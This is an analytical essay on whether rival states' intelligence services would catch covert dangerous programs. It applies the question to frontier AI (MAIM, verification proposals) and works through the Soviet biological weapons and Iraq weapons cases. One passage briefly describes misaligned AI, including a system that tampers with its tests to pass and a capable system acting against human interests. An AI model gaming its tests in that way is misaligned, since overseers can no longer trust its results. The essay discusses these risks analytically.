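# Rival Intelligence Services as Detectors and Exposers of Dangerous Weapons and AI Programs

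## The claim that rivals would catch and expose a dangerous program

Governments spy on each other's weapons, and since 1945 their intelligence services have directed much of that spying at nuclear and biological arms, especially covert programs, whose existence, size or purpose a state hides from other states. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether intelligence services could monitor AI projects in the same way. Companies in the United States and China run frontier AI projects, which aim to build systems that match or surpass the most capable in existence, and both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power.

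The argument is roughly that rivalry protects against dangerous programs because, when several states can build a dangerous technology, each watches the others to avoid being surprised. On this account, a state that hides a reckless project will have hostile, well-funded observers looking for it. One of them will find it and expose it to embarrass a competitor. Shame, sanctions or sabotage will then stop the project or force its owners to make it safer. Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't require states to trust each other or sign agreements.

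### Who relies on it

Few authors defend the whole argument, but several rely on part of it. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely heavily on rivals watching each other. They forecast that no great power would let a rival develop superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, unchallenged. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by a strike on its data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

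States can only sabotage AI programs they know about. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) are fairly confident that states can detect rivals' programs. They argue that spy agencies need little excuse to investigate foreign AI development, and that security at most labs is lax enough for a well-resourced state to get the information. They want states to start with their own spying and move over time to mutually agreed verification.

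A month earlier, AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits, had published a guest commentary on this weakness, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). It describes two ways monitoring could fail. American intelligence services might miss a powerful new model design in China and respond too late. Or they might see China stockpiling high-end chips for a national cloud computing service, wrongly conclude that it was surging ahead, and order sabotage. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the scheme's red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That seems a fair defense of MAIM against having no scheme at all, but it doesn't show that rivals will see well enough to detect a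 dangerous program.

Some writers also cite exposure as a reason to prefer several AI developers to one. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, lists as one drawback of merging Western projects that fewer people outside the project would have both the technical skill and the incentive to expose malpractice. Competitors also have a reason to scrutinize each other's systems. The paper is about Western projects, not hostile states, and Forethought calls its overall conclusion very uncertain.

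The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slowdown deal between the United States and China, likewise argues that a company with access to a competitor's work has an incentive to report reckless, dangerous or illegal conduct. But it cautions that every company would still be biased against industry-wide rules, so a dangerous practice they all share might go unreported. The plan also assumes agreed access to data centers. Without it, the two governments would have to hope that their spying and hacking were good enough, or trust each other not to cheat.

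Other arguments for having several AI powers barely address whether rivals would monitor each other. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues for an additional, multinational AI power so that its members keep their sovereignty and gain more say in global AI governance. A forum essay, *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, argues partly from history that plural institutions are more resilient, and warns that fear of a takeover by one project could provoke rivals into attacking first. Whether more AI powers would make the world safer on balance is a separate question from whether they would catch each other's dangerous programs.

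### The detection chain

Exposure protects people only if five steps, together called the detection chain, happen in order. If any step fails, the program keeps running. The probabilities in the table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

| Step | What has to happen | Chance, if all earlier steps succeeded | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An outside service obtains a sign of the program in time to matter | 0.8 | 0.8 |
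| Assessment | Analysts judge correctly what the sign means, including the program's purpose and progress | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Disclosure | The state passes on what it knows, to the accused state, to an international body or to the public | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Belief | The audience accepts the accusation | 0.6 | 0.168 |
| Change | The accused state stops the program or makes it safer | 0.5 | 0.084 |

The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the five:

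0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.084

Each of the five steps here has at least an even chance of succeeding, but all five succeed together only about one time in twelve. For an even chance overall, each step would need a probability of about 0.87.

Raising detection from 0.8 to a perfect 1 would lift the product only from 0.084 to 0.105, while a government that always disclosed what it had correctly worked out would double it to 0.168. On these numbers, greater willingness to disclose would help much more than better detection. But a service has reasons to keep quiet. Publishing can reveal how it got the information. AI Frontiers also notes how little separates spying on a rival's AI progress from stealing the secrets to get there first, and a state that has just stolen a useful method has little reason to disclose the theft.

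Each probability in the third column is conditional on the earlier steps because the steps are not independent. For example, a defector who arrives with documents makes the program easier to assess correctly and the accusation more believable. Multiplying average success rates from unrelated cases could therefore give a badly wrong total. The chain also covers only programs that exist, so it leaves out false alarms, in which a service concludes that a program exists when it does not. A service can usually miss fewer programs by raising the alarm on weaker signs, but it will then accuse more innocent states.

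MAIM requires fewer steps, because a saboteur has to detect the project, assess it and act, but does not have to disclose it or be believed. The same invented figures give 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28, more than three times the result for the full sequence. However, outsiders have no chance to examine the evidence before the attack. In AI Frontiers' example of the misread chip stockpile, a public accusation would have allowed China to show what the chips were for and other governments to doubt the charge.

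A defender of the claim could reasonably answer that fear of the chain succeeding may keep a government from starting a program. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, treats restraint as dependent on states believing that others will detect violations and attach consequences to them. But a one-in-twelve chance is a weak deterrent unless the consequences are very large. If a government keeps the whole prize when the chain fails, but loses it and suffers a penalty when the chain succeeds, then at a probability of 0.084 the penalty must be about eleven times as large as the prize before cheating stops being worthwhile on average. For leaders who think superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, it is hard to name a penalty that large short of war.

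### How outsiders look

Detection begins with a signature, an observable trace of an activity, such as heat, power use, emissions, purchases or hiring. Services pick up signatures in five main ways:

- Imagery is pictures from satellites and aircraft. A photograph of a new hall with rows of large cooling units suggests a data center.
- Intercepted signals are other people's calls, messages and data traffic, for instance a ministry official asking a plant manager why a shipment of centrifuge parts is late.
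- Physical sensors measure what an activity gives off. In September 1949 an American weather plane fitted with filter paper collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific, which told Washington that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.
- Human sources are defectors, recruited agents and whistleblowers. A microbiologist who worked at a plant can explain what it was making, which a photograph of the roof cannot.
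- Open sources are whatever is public or on sale, such as customs records, scientific papers and job advertisements.

Imagery and open-source intelligence overlap in practice. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how a private group, the Open Nuclear Network, used commercial satellite pictures to reveal new tunneling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. No government had to agree to the disclosure.

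Arms control negotiators use the term "national technical means" for satellites, signal interception and other sensors that a state uses to watch another without its permission. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to anything a state can do alone to check on AI, including rewarding whistleblowers and tracing large payments. They list at least one way to evade each method. A state that expects to be watched will practice denial and deception, hiding real signs and planting false ones.

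### Spying, inspection and self-reporting

Unilateral spying works against a state that has signed no agreement, which is why the claim about rivals depends on it. Under agreed inspection, a state admits outsiders on terms it has accepted, and they can count equipment, read records and interview staff. A developer's own reporting is the cheapest source and can cover matters that no outsider would think to ask about, but it depends on the developer's honesty, and the developer has the most to hide.

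Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) describes a system in which states declare their AI chips, inspectors visit data centers to count them, and cameras or devices on the chips then confirm that they have not been moved. The report prefers tracking chips through a narrow supply chain to searching for secret data centers, partly because secret data centers may be hard to detect. Scher and Thiergart think it is feasible to verify many AI agreements, given strong political will and some participation by the monitored countries. Their optimism is about inspection, so it lends little support to the idea that rivals could catch a dangerous program by spying alone.

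Much of the experience behind such proposals comes from weapons treaties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes two models in its title from the nuclear field and argues that decades of arms control have given the main states deep expertise in monitoring an adversary.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention has no inspectorate, so a state that suspects another can only consult that state or complain to the United Nations Security Council. The Soviet Union ran a vast covert program while it was a member. Biology is also dual use, since the same fermentation tank can serve a vaccine maker or a weapons plant.

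The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 took effect in 1970. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which agree to negotiate toward disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of their nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out those inspections. Its staff compare a state's declarations with what they find on site, and Wasil and colleagues note that the agency also uses satellite imagery to check declarations and plan visits. Member states can give the agency intelligence, and its governing board can report violators to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish them itself.

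### What would make an AI project dangerous

In a nuclear or biological program, the forbidden thing is a weapon or the material for one. AI has no equally definite forbidden thing, and people tend to conflate two different dangers.

A reckless project is one whose developers proceed without the safeguards its known risks require. An example is a lab that trains a system able to break into computer networks, then runs it unmonitored on machines connected to the internet. A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. A small example is a system trained to write working software that learns to tamper with the tests instead. The larger worry is a highly capable system that acts on its own against human interests.

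A lab can be reckless without producing a misaligned system, or produce one despite being careful. Spies have a better chance of detecting recklessness, because it leaves evidence that people inside the project know about, such as a skipped test or an overruled objection. The developers themselves may not have noticed misalignment, so a rival service could read every project document and still not learn of it.

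Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. They also expect a race to weaken safety practices, so the rivalry that is supposed to catch reckless projects would also help create them. Even a rival with full access to a project would need some view of which safeguards it ought to have had before judging it reckless. Wasil and colleagues point out that it is still very uncertain what safeguards misalignment would require, and many experts think that working them out could take years or decades.

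## The Soviet biological weapons program, hidden inside a treaty

At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972, and was in breach of it from the day it took effect in March 1975. The book review *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Carus, 2014) calls this possibly the most serious arms control failure of the Cold War.

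This case tests whether rivals catch covert programs when conditions favor detection. The United States and Britain had large intelligence services and, for most of the period, bad relations with Moscow. Both had once run germ weapons programs, so their experts knew what such work involved.

### How the treaty came to have no inspectors

President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons program on November 25, 1969. Britain had also given up its biological weapons, and it proposed a treaty banning them separately from chemical weapons. Moscow opposed the idea until 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the American and Soviet negotiators who settled the final text removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Members could therefore lawfully study dangerous germs, and outsiders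 had no right to inspect their work.

Part of the push for a bigger Soviet program came from scientists. Soviet biology lagged far behind the West's, and *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) argues that biologists used the military's interest in weapons to bring genetic engineering into the country.

American deception may also have played a part. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent passed on claims that the United States was secretly continuing its work. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to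 expand. In their 2012 history of the program, he and Zilinskas were less sure, and allowed that it may have reinforced a belief in Moscow that the Americans had never stopped. Soviet intelligence never found an American program, because there wasn't one, but that apparently did little to dispel the belief.

### Biopreparat and its cover stories

As part of the expansion, the state built up Biopreparat from the mid-1970s to work alongside the military program. This large network of institutes and plants passed for a civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology enterprise but took orders from the Ministry of Defense. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across Biopreparat and the ministries of defense, agriculture and health, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

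The size of the program's workforce is harder to establish. *Strategic Studies Quarterly*'s review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, puts the total at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. Nobody outside Russia can check that figure against personnel files, because the archives are closed. The book relies heavily on interviews with about a dozen former weapons scientists and dozens of other sources, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

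Even if 65,000 is right, far fewer people knew enough to give the secret away. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, describes a system of "legends", cover stories that explained each secret activity as peaceful or defensive. If a regional official grew curious about a Biopreparat institute, its managers told him that its work was secret because it was defensive. The Soviet Union did have a defensive program, and most of its scientists knew nothing of the offensive one. Most of the offensive program's staff did not know the purpose of their own work.

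### What Western services knew before 1979

Western agencies knew little about Soviet germ weapons at first. In the 1940s, the best foreign information came from German officers who had questioned prisoners of war, and some of it was badly wrong. The Germans placed one suspect institute near Moscow, but it was in Saratov, about 750 kilometers away.

In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe the declassified American intelligence on Soviet biological work as "relatively thin" before 1972, "meager and often of dubious value" from 1970 to 1979, and only somewhat better from 1980 to 1990, in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The intelligence was therefore worst in the decade when Moscow signed the treaty and built Biopreparat.

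The treaty probably contributed to this. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that after the American program ended and the convention opened for signature, Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets, and let their specialists retire or move to other work. In 1979 a senior British official still described the threat from biological weapons as nebulous. Rivals have less incentive to look when they think there is nothing to find, and an agreement that nobody could verify had persuaded governments of that.

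### The outbreak in Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Compound 19, a military site that American analysts already suspected of germ weapons research, stood just upwind of the affected neighborhood.

Western governments did not notice at the time. In October a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet émigrés briefly reported a germ accident. More detailed stories followed early in 1980, and British and West German papers picked them up. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the previous spring and found possible signs of a serious accident: roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the defense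 minister, Dmitri Ustinov. The satellites and intercepts had picked up traces of the emergency as it happened, but analysts recognized them only after émigrés had told them where and when to look.

In mid-October 1979 CIA analysts considered a weapons accident one possible explanation but thought the evidence too weak to tie the deaths to an illegal store of germs. Their suspicions grew over the winter as more accounts arrived. By mid-March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee, in its *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, blamed an accident at the military site and judged it highly probable that an active weapons program continued there. The State Department agreed that the accident pointed to biological warfare stocks but dissented on current production, which it thought no one had shown.

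The American ambassador raised the outbreak with the Soviet foreign ministry on March 17, and the press reported the accusation within a day. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reported that a State Department spokesman spoke of "disturbing indications" of a treaty violation. The convention's members were meeting in Geneva that month to review how it was working.

The Soviet foreign ministry replied on March 20. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Soviet Reply to Démarche on Sverdlovsk BW Incident* (1980), the ministry confirmed an anthrax outbreak but called it natural. It said people had fallen ill from eating the meat of infected animals, sold in breach of veterinary rules. It denied that there had been any quarantine and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to discredit the convention during its review conference.

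Washington rejected the explanation within days (Beecher, 1980, *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim*). Britain, its closest ally, was more guarded. Asked in Parliament on April 16, the Foreign Office minister Douglas Hurd noted the Soviet explanation and found some features of the reports "puzzling", but he did not accuse Moscow of anything (Hansard, 1980). The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and many people could reasonably suspect that the charge was just another part of the worsening quarrel between Washington and Moscow.

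### The scientists who found the meat account plausible

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime campaigner against biological weapons, to examine its evidence, and he came away doubtful. The deaths had continued for nearly two months, which analysts explained by supposing that some victims breathed in the germ and others later ate contaminated meat. Meselson saw no evidence of the intestinal cases this explanation required, which made him distrust the sources, mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time told him that he had noticed nothing unusual.

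Meselson also had grounds to doubt the intelligence agencies more broadly. The Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union's allies of using a fungal toxin, "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators, including Meselson, eventually found unsubstantiated. *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a public booklet the Defense Intelligence Agency issued in 1986, presented this charge alongside the true accusation that Moscow kept an offensive program in violation of the treaty. Readers who rejected the toxin charge had less reason to believe the accusation about the offensive program.

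Moscow took advantage of the doubts. It invited Meselson to visit in August 1986, just before the next review conference, and gave him a new, detailed version of the meat story. In April 1988 three Soviet health officials presented it at meetings Meselson arranged in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. He called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what was then known about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. The State Department (1988) complained in a cable that Moscow was dealing mainly with private groups in the United States and also needed to answer the government's questions through official channels.

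Intelligence officials had good objections to the Soviet explanation. Einsel (1988), in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a secret memo to the CIA's deputy director, examined the new Soviet figures of 79 cases and 64 deaths. Two-thirds of the cases were male, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. Einsel thought this fitted an accident affecting people at work far better than families eating bad meat. According to Soviet statistics, the whole country normally had about 17 intestinal cases a year. Yet he advised that there was little to say publicly beyond what was already in the 1986 booklet. That seems a mistake, since much of his argument used figures the Soviets had provided.

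The dispute ended only when Russia let outside researchers in. Meselson led a team to the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The researchers examined autopsy slides that showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax, interviewed families and mapped where victims had been. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in November 1994, reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. The paper concluded that an airborne leak from the site had caused the deaths.

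American analysts had been right about the main point 14 years earlier, but wrong about many of the details. The extract from the 1986 booklet that Einsel attached to his memo attributes the leak to a probable explosion, cites reports of hundreds of deaths and gives an estimate of up to 10 kilograms of escaped anthrax spores. People from the program later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. Analysts also hadn't needed contaminated meat to explain the late deaths, because inhaled anthrax can take weeks to make someone ill.

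The field study did not settle the purpose of Compound 19 either. Meselson and colleagues estimated the release at no more than a gram, which was consistent with defensive research, while American weapons specialists insisted that it must have been pounds. Only people from inside the program could say what the site was for.

### What Pasechnik added

In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. British intelligence flew him to England within hours and debriefed him over several years.

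Pasechnik could explain that his institute belonged to a weapons network headquartered in Biopreparat, and that scientists there were engineering new strains. No satellite picture showed this. His account let analysts treat scattered civilian institutes as parts of one program. There was still a great deal he could not have told them. Zilinskas points out that even senior Biopreparat staff lacked clearance for high-level decisions, and nobody from the military side has spoken truthfully about it in public.

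The West got its decisive source because he chose to leave, 14 and a half years after the treaty took effect. No Western service had recruited him. Rivalry did help in one way, by giving him a foreign government to go to that would protect him and had experts able to question him.

### Two years of private protest

Britain shared what it had learned with the United States, and neither government made it public. President Bush did not mention it when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta in early December 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal Soviet papers showing that officials knew Pasechnik could reveal their secrets and decided that same month to keep saying that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was natural. In January the foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with the West and saying that the matter was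 under investigation. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict Moscow's past statements that it had never had such weapons. The foreign ministry withdrew the wording the next day.

On May 14, 1990, the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. Leitenberg dates it to mid-March, but a letter sent to Gorbachev on May 15 supports the later date. In it, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, gave a selective account of the program. That week the American secretary of state, James Baker, handed a paper on the program to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, in a car on the way to a monastery, with only two interpreters present. Shevardnadze replied that he didn't think it could be true but would check. In August he used talking points stating flatly that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

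By Leitenberg's count, Western leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. The two governments were discreet because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev further. He was accepting German reunification and deep cuts in other weapons while food ran short and republics demanded independence. A public accusation could have done their interests more harm than the germ program seemed to justify.

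Sources disagree on how much Gorbachev knew. Leitenberg is certain from Politburo documents that he knew of the illegal program and lied about it, while Hoffman finds his role before Zaikov's letter unclear. Zilinskas reports that Gorbachev approved a secret decree in 1987 to scale the program back gradually. The Politburo had begun discussing whether to destroy stockpiles in November 1986, when talks on a chemical weapons treaty raised the prospect of foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Some of the cutbacks therefore began before Pasechnik defected, and the prospect of inspections seems to have influenced them more than any rival's accusation.

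Moscow eventually agreed to visits, and British and American experts toured sites in January 1991. They left more suspicious than when they arrived. The cover-up continued after the Soviet Union broke up that December.

### Yeltsin's admission and the talks that stalled

Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. In February 1992 he told Bush that the Americans had been right about the treaty and the accident. He repeated this in interviews that spring, and when a reporter asked why he had kept quiet for so long, he began, "First, nobody asked me about it." In April he decreed that Russia would abide by the convention.

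Later in 1992 Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States, where he became known as Ken Alibek. His position had given him a wider view of the program than Pasechnik's, and Wampler and Blanton note that his account made the Reagan administration's accusations look too mild. He also said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale, which contradicted the idea that it was doing defensive research. Insider accounts like his still need checking, because Alibek also described long-range missiles with germ warheads, and Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had them.

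London and Washington had evidence from new defectors and maintained that the program was still running in September 1992. They pressed Russia into the Trilateral Statement, in which it promised access to its military biological sites. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks on how visits would work until the three governments gave up in 1996. Western aid programs did open the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, and the staff there moved to legitimate work. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014, and he could not say whether or when the program had ended. Russia has since returned to officially denying that an offensive program ever existed.

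### How long it took

The table counts from the decision at the end of 1971, and from March 1975, when the treaty took effect.

| Date | What happened | Time since the decision | Time since the treaty took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | US analysts report rumors of an accident in Sverdlovsk | 7 years 10 months | 4 years 7 months |
| March 1980 | Washington accuses Moscow in public | 8 years 3 months | 5 years |
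| October 1989 | Pasechnik confirms the program to Britain | 17 years 10 months | 14 years 7 months |
| May 1990 | Britain and the United States protest in private | 18 years 5 months | 15 years 2 months |
| May 1992 | Yeltsin has admitted the program in public | 20 years 5 months | 17 years 2 months |

About 38 percent of the time between the decision and Yeltsin's public admission passed before serious suspicion arose, another 49 percent between suspicion and confirmation, and the last 13 percent between confirmation and the admission. These dates make the services look a little quicker than they were, since the suspicion of 1979 concerned a single military site and not Biopreparat. But American analysts had suspected that site before the outbreak, and the declassified assessment does not give the date when their suspicion began.

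### Why biological programs leave few signs

Outsiders saw signs of the weapons program at Sverdlovsk only because something went wrong. A germ weapons program normally produces very little that a distant sensor can detect. A laboratory growing bacteria releases nothing comparable to the dust from a nuclear test unless its safety equipment fails. The laboratory can also be quite small, and its purchases look like those of a hospital supplier or a vaccine company.

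The Soviet program did not need a large stock of finished weapons. Leitenberg describes seven or eight "mobilization" plants that the state kept ready to begin mass production if it expected a major war. In peacetime, such a plant could make ordinary products or nothing. An analyst with photographs of one would still have had to judge what the state intended to do with it later, because photographs can't show intent.

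It was hard to prove what the work was for, even from inside a laboratory. The convention allows protective work, and the cover stories exploited this, so a visitor who found a suspicious culture in a freezer would probably be told it was for vaccine research. Departments also kept their work secret from one another, so an intelligence service that recruited one scientist might learn only what his own laboratory did and the false reason his managers had given him for doing it.

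Inspectors with a right to visit at short notice would have had a better chance of detecting the program. But according to a State Department history, Soviet negotiators resisted on-site inspection in the chemical weapons talks of the late 1970s as well.

### Was the failure one of intelligence or of politics?

A defender of the intelligence services could object that their information was good enough and governments failed to act on it. Less than a year after the outbreak, American agencies had correctly identified the disease, the compound and the kind of accident. In 1986, three years before Pasechnik arrived, the Defense Intelligence Agency publicly accused Moscow of running an offensive program.

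The objection has some force for the 1980s. But politicians had little evidence to ignore before the outbreak, and what the agencies gave them afterwards was inconclusive. The agencies knew of one compound in a system of dozens of facilities, could not prove what it was for, and disagreed about whether production was continuing. A formal complaint would have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. More political will would probably have achieved little without better evidence or a right to inspect.

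The objection is much stronger from October 1989 on, when London and Washington had a source who could describe the program from inside. They chose to keep his evidence private because they valued Gorbachev's cooperation on other matters, and that decision accounts for most of the last two and a half years of concealment. It is less certain that going public would have closed the program sooner, since the generals who had run it kept their posts even after Yeltsin's public confession.

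## Iraq's missed program before 1991 and its supposed program in 2003

Western services saw few signs of Soviet germ weapons because Moscow hid its program well. Evidence from Iraq was also scarce, and they misjudged it twice. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they badly underestimated Iraq's covert nuclear program. By 2003 Iraq had given up its nuclear work and destroyed its germ weapons, but American and British analysts believed otherwise, and their governments used that belief to justify an invasion.

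### The program outsiders missed

Building a uranium bomb requires enriching uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1 percent to around 90 percent. Iraq began formal work on enrichment soon after its war with Iran started in 1980 and tried several methods at once. By 1990 its engineers had built four centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outward.

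After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American intelligence agencies had strong reason to look for Iraqi work on nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive notes that the first President Bush cited Iraq's pursuit of nuclear weapons as one reason to act. Yet the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, part of a later presidential inquiry, reports that in November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons program.

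International inspectors had missed the nuclear program too. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA staff regularly visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad to check the uranium that Iraq had declared. They found it all there, but did not search the other buildings, where scientists were secretly working on enrichment.

Analysts had also discounted one of Iraq's main methods, electromagnetic separation, which Western specialists regarded as obsolete. It sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so that they land in a separate collector. American engineers used it during the Second World War to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then dropped it because it used huge amounts of electricity and labor for a small output. Its age helped Iraq, because much of the design had been published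 and local factories could make many of the parts. Foreign services watching for purchases of centrifuge equipment therefore had less to detect.

After its defeat in 1991, Iraq was forced to accept inspectors with far wider rights. Defectors told Western services about its enrichment work. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying equipment away from a military site near Falluja while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Such evidence led Iraq to admit to large enrichment programs, though it still hid the extent of its centrifuge work. American analysts concluded that Iraq "had been much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected".

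The number of known sites gives a rough idea of how much of Iraq's nuclear program American intelligence missed. According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, commissioned by the US Air Force, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list just before the bombing began in January 1991. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty.

### What came out in 1995

Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ran Iraq's weapons industries. After the 1991 Gulf War, he ordered his staff to collect the incriminating nuclear papers and equipment and hide them from the IAEA. He also told a senior scientist to keep at least one set of the documents.

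The concealment began to fail early in 1995. Inspectors from UNSCOM, the United Nations commission responsible for disarming Iraq, confronted officials with evidence that in 1988 Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its small civilian biotechnology industry could use. In August, Kamil fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government expected him to talk, so it released a large cache of documents.

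Iraq now admitted that before the war it had produced 30,165 liters of germ weapons agent and had armed 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with it. The American agencies had estimated production at up to 1,000 liters, about a thirtieth of that amount. Iraq also gave a fuller account of its centrifuges and disclosed that after invading Kuwait it had begun a crash effort to make a single nuclear bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring.

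But almost all of this concerned the past. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, writes that Kamil also told his questioners that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material and that the programs were moribund. The public heard instead that he had described continuing programs. Jervis, a political scientist who had studied the failure for the US government, could not explain who had spread the false version or why the agencies paid so little attention to what Kamil had actually said.

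The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that Kamil had been largely right. Iraq had ended its nuclear work in 1991, destroyed its germ weapons that year, and probably destroyed the rest of its bulk agent by 1992. But it kept a plant at Al-Hakam, where it could have revived the biological program, until UNSCOM supervised the plant's destruction in 1996. The revelations of 1995 therefore made Iraq look more dangerous when little of its weapons effort was left.

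### The estimate of October 2002

For several years American analysts were fairly candid about how little they knew. In 1997 they judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb, but they could not say whether that period had begun. The inspectors left in December 1998, and the agencies found no good substitute. As late as December 2000, analysts saw no major steps toward rebuilding the nuclear program.

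The American intelligence agencies had hardened their position by October 2002. That month, while Congress was considering whether to authorize force, they completed a National Intelligence Estimate, which is their joint judgment. Most agencies concluded with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and could have a weapon within the decade. They had high confidence that it possessed biological weapons, and thought it probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons.

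The Carnegie Endowment observes that the agencies prepared this estimate much faster than usual, went well beyond their agreed assessments of the previous five years, and recorded more serious dissents than in any other declassified estimate. The public version disclosed only that some specialists disagreed about one important item, a purchase of aluminum tubes.

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminum alloy. It sought more than 100,000 of them (Albright 2003). The CIA decided that they were most likely centrifuge rotors. The Army's conventional-weapons specialists supported that view, saying the tubes would make poor rocket bodies. But nuclear specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were for an 81-millimeter artillery rocket, the Nasser 81, and the IAEA came to the same view.

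The rocket explanation was easy to check. The WMD Commission found that the tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in the Nasser rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Army's two main rocket analysts did not know the Nasser's dimensions. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused in September 2002 because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

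The tubes were also poorly suited to enrichment. A prototype that Iraq had built before the Gulf War could separate four to five times as much uranium as a machine made with these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines made with the tubes to produce one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department noted that no country trying to get the bomb had ever operated so many. CIA analysts replied that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was outdated. The electromagnetic program made that a reasonable view, but the same argument could be used to dismiss almost any evidence that equipment was poorly suited to enrichment.

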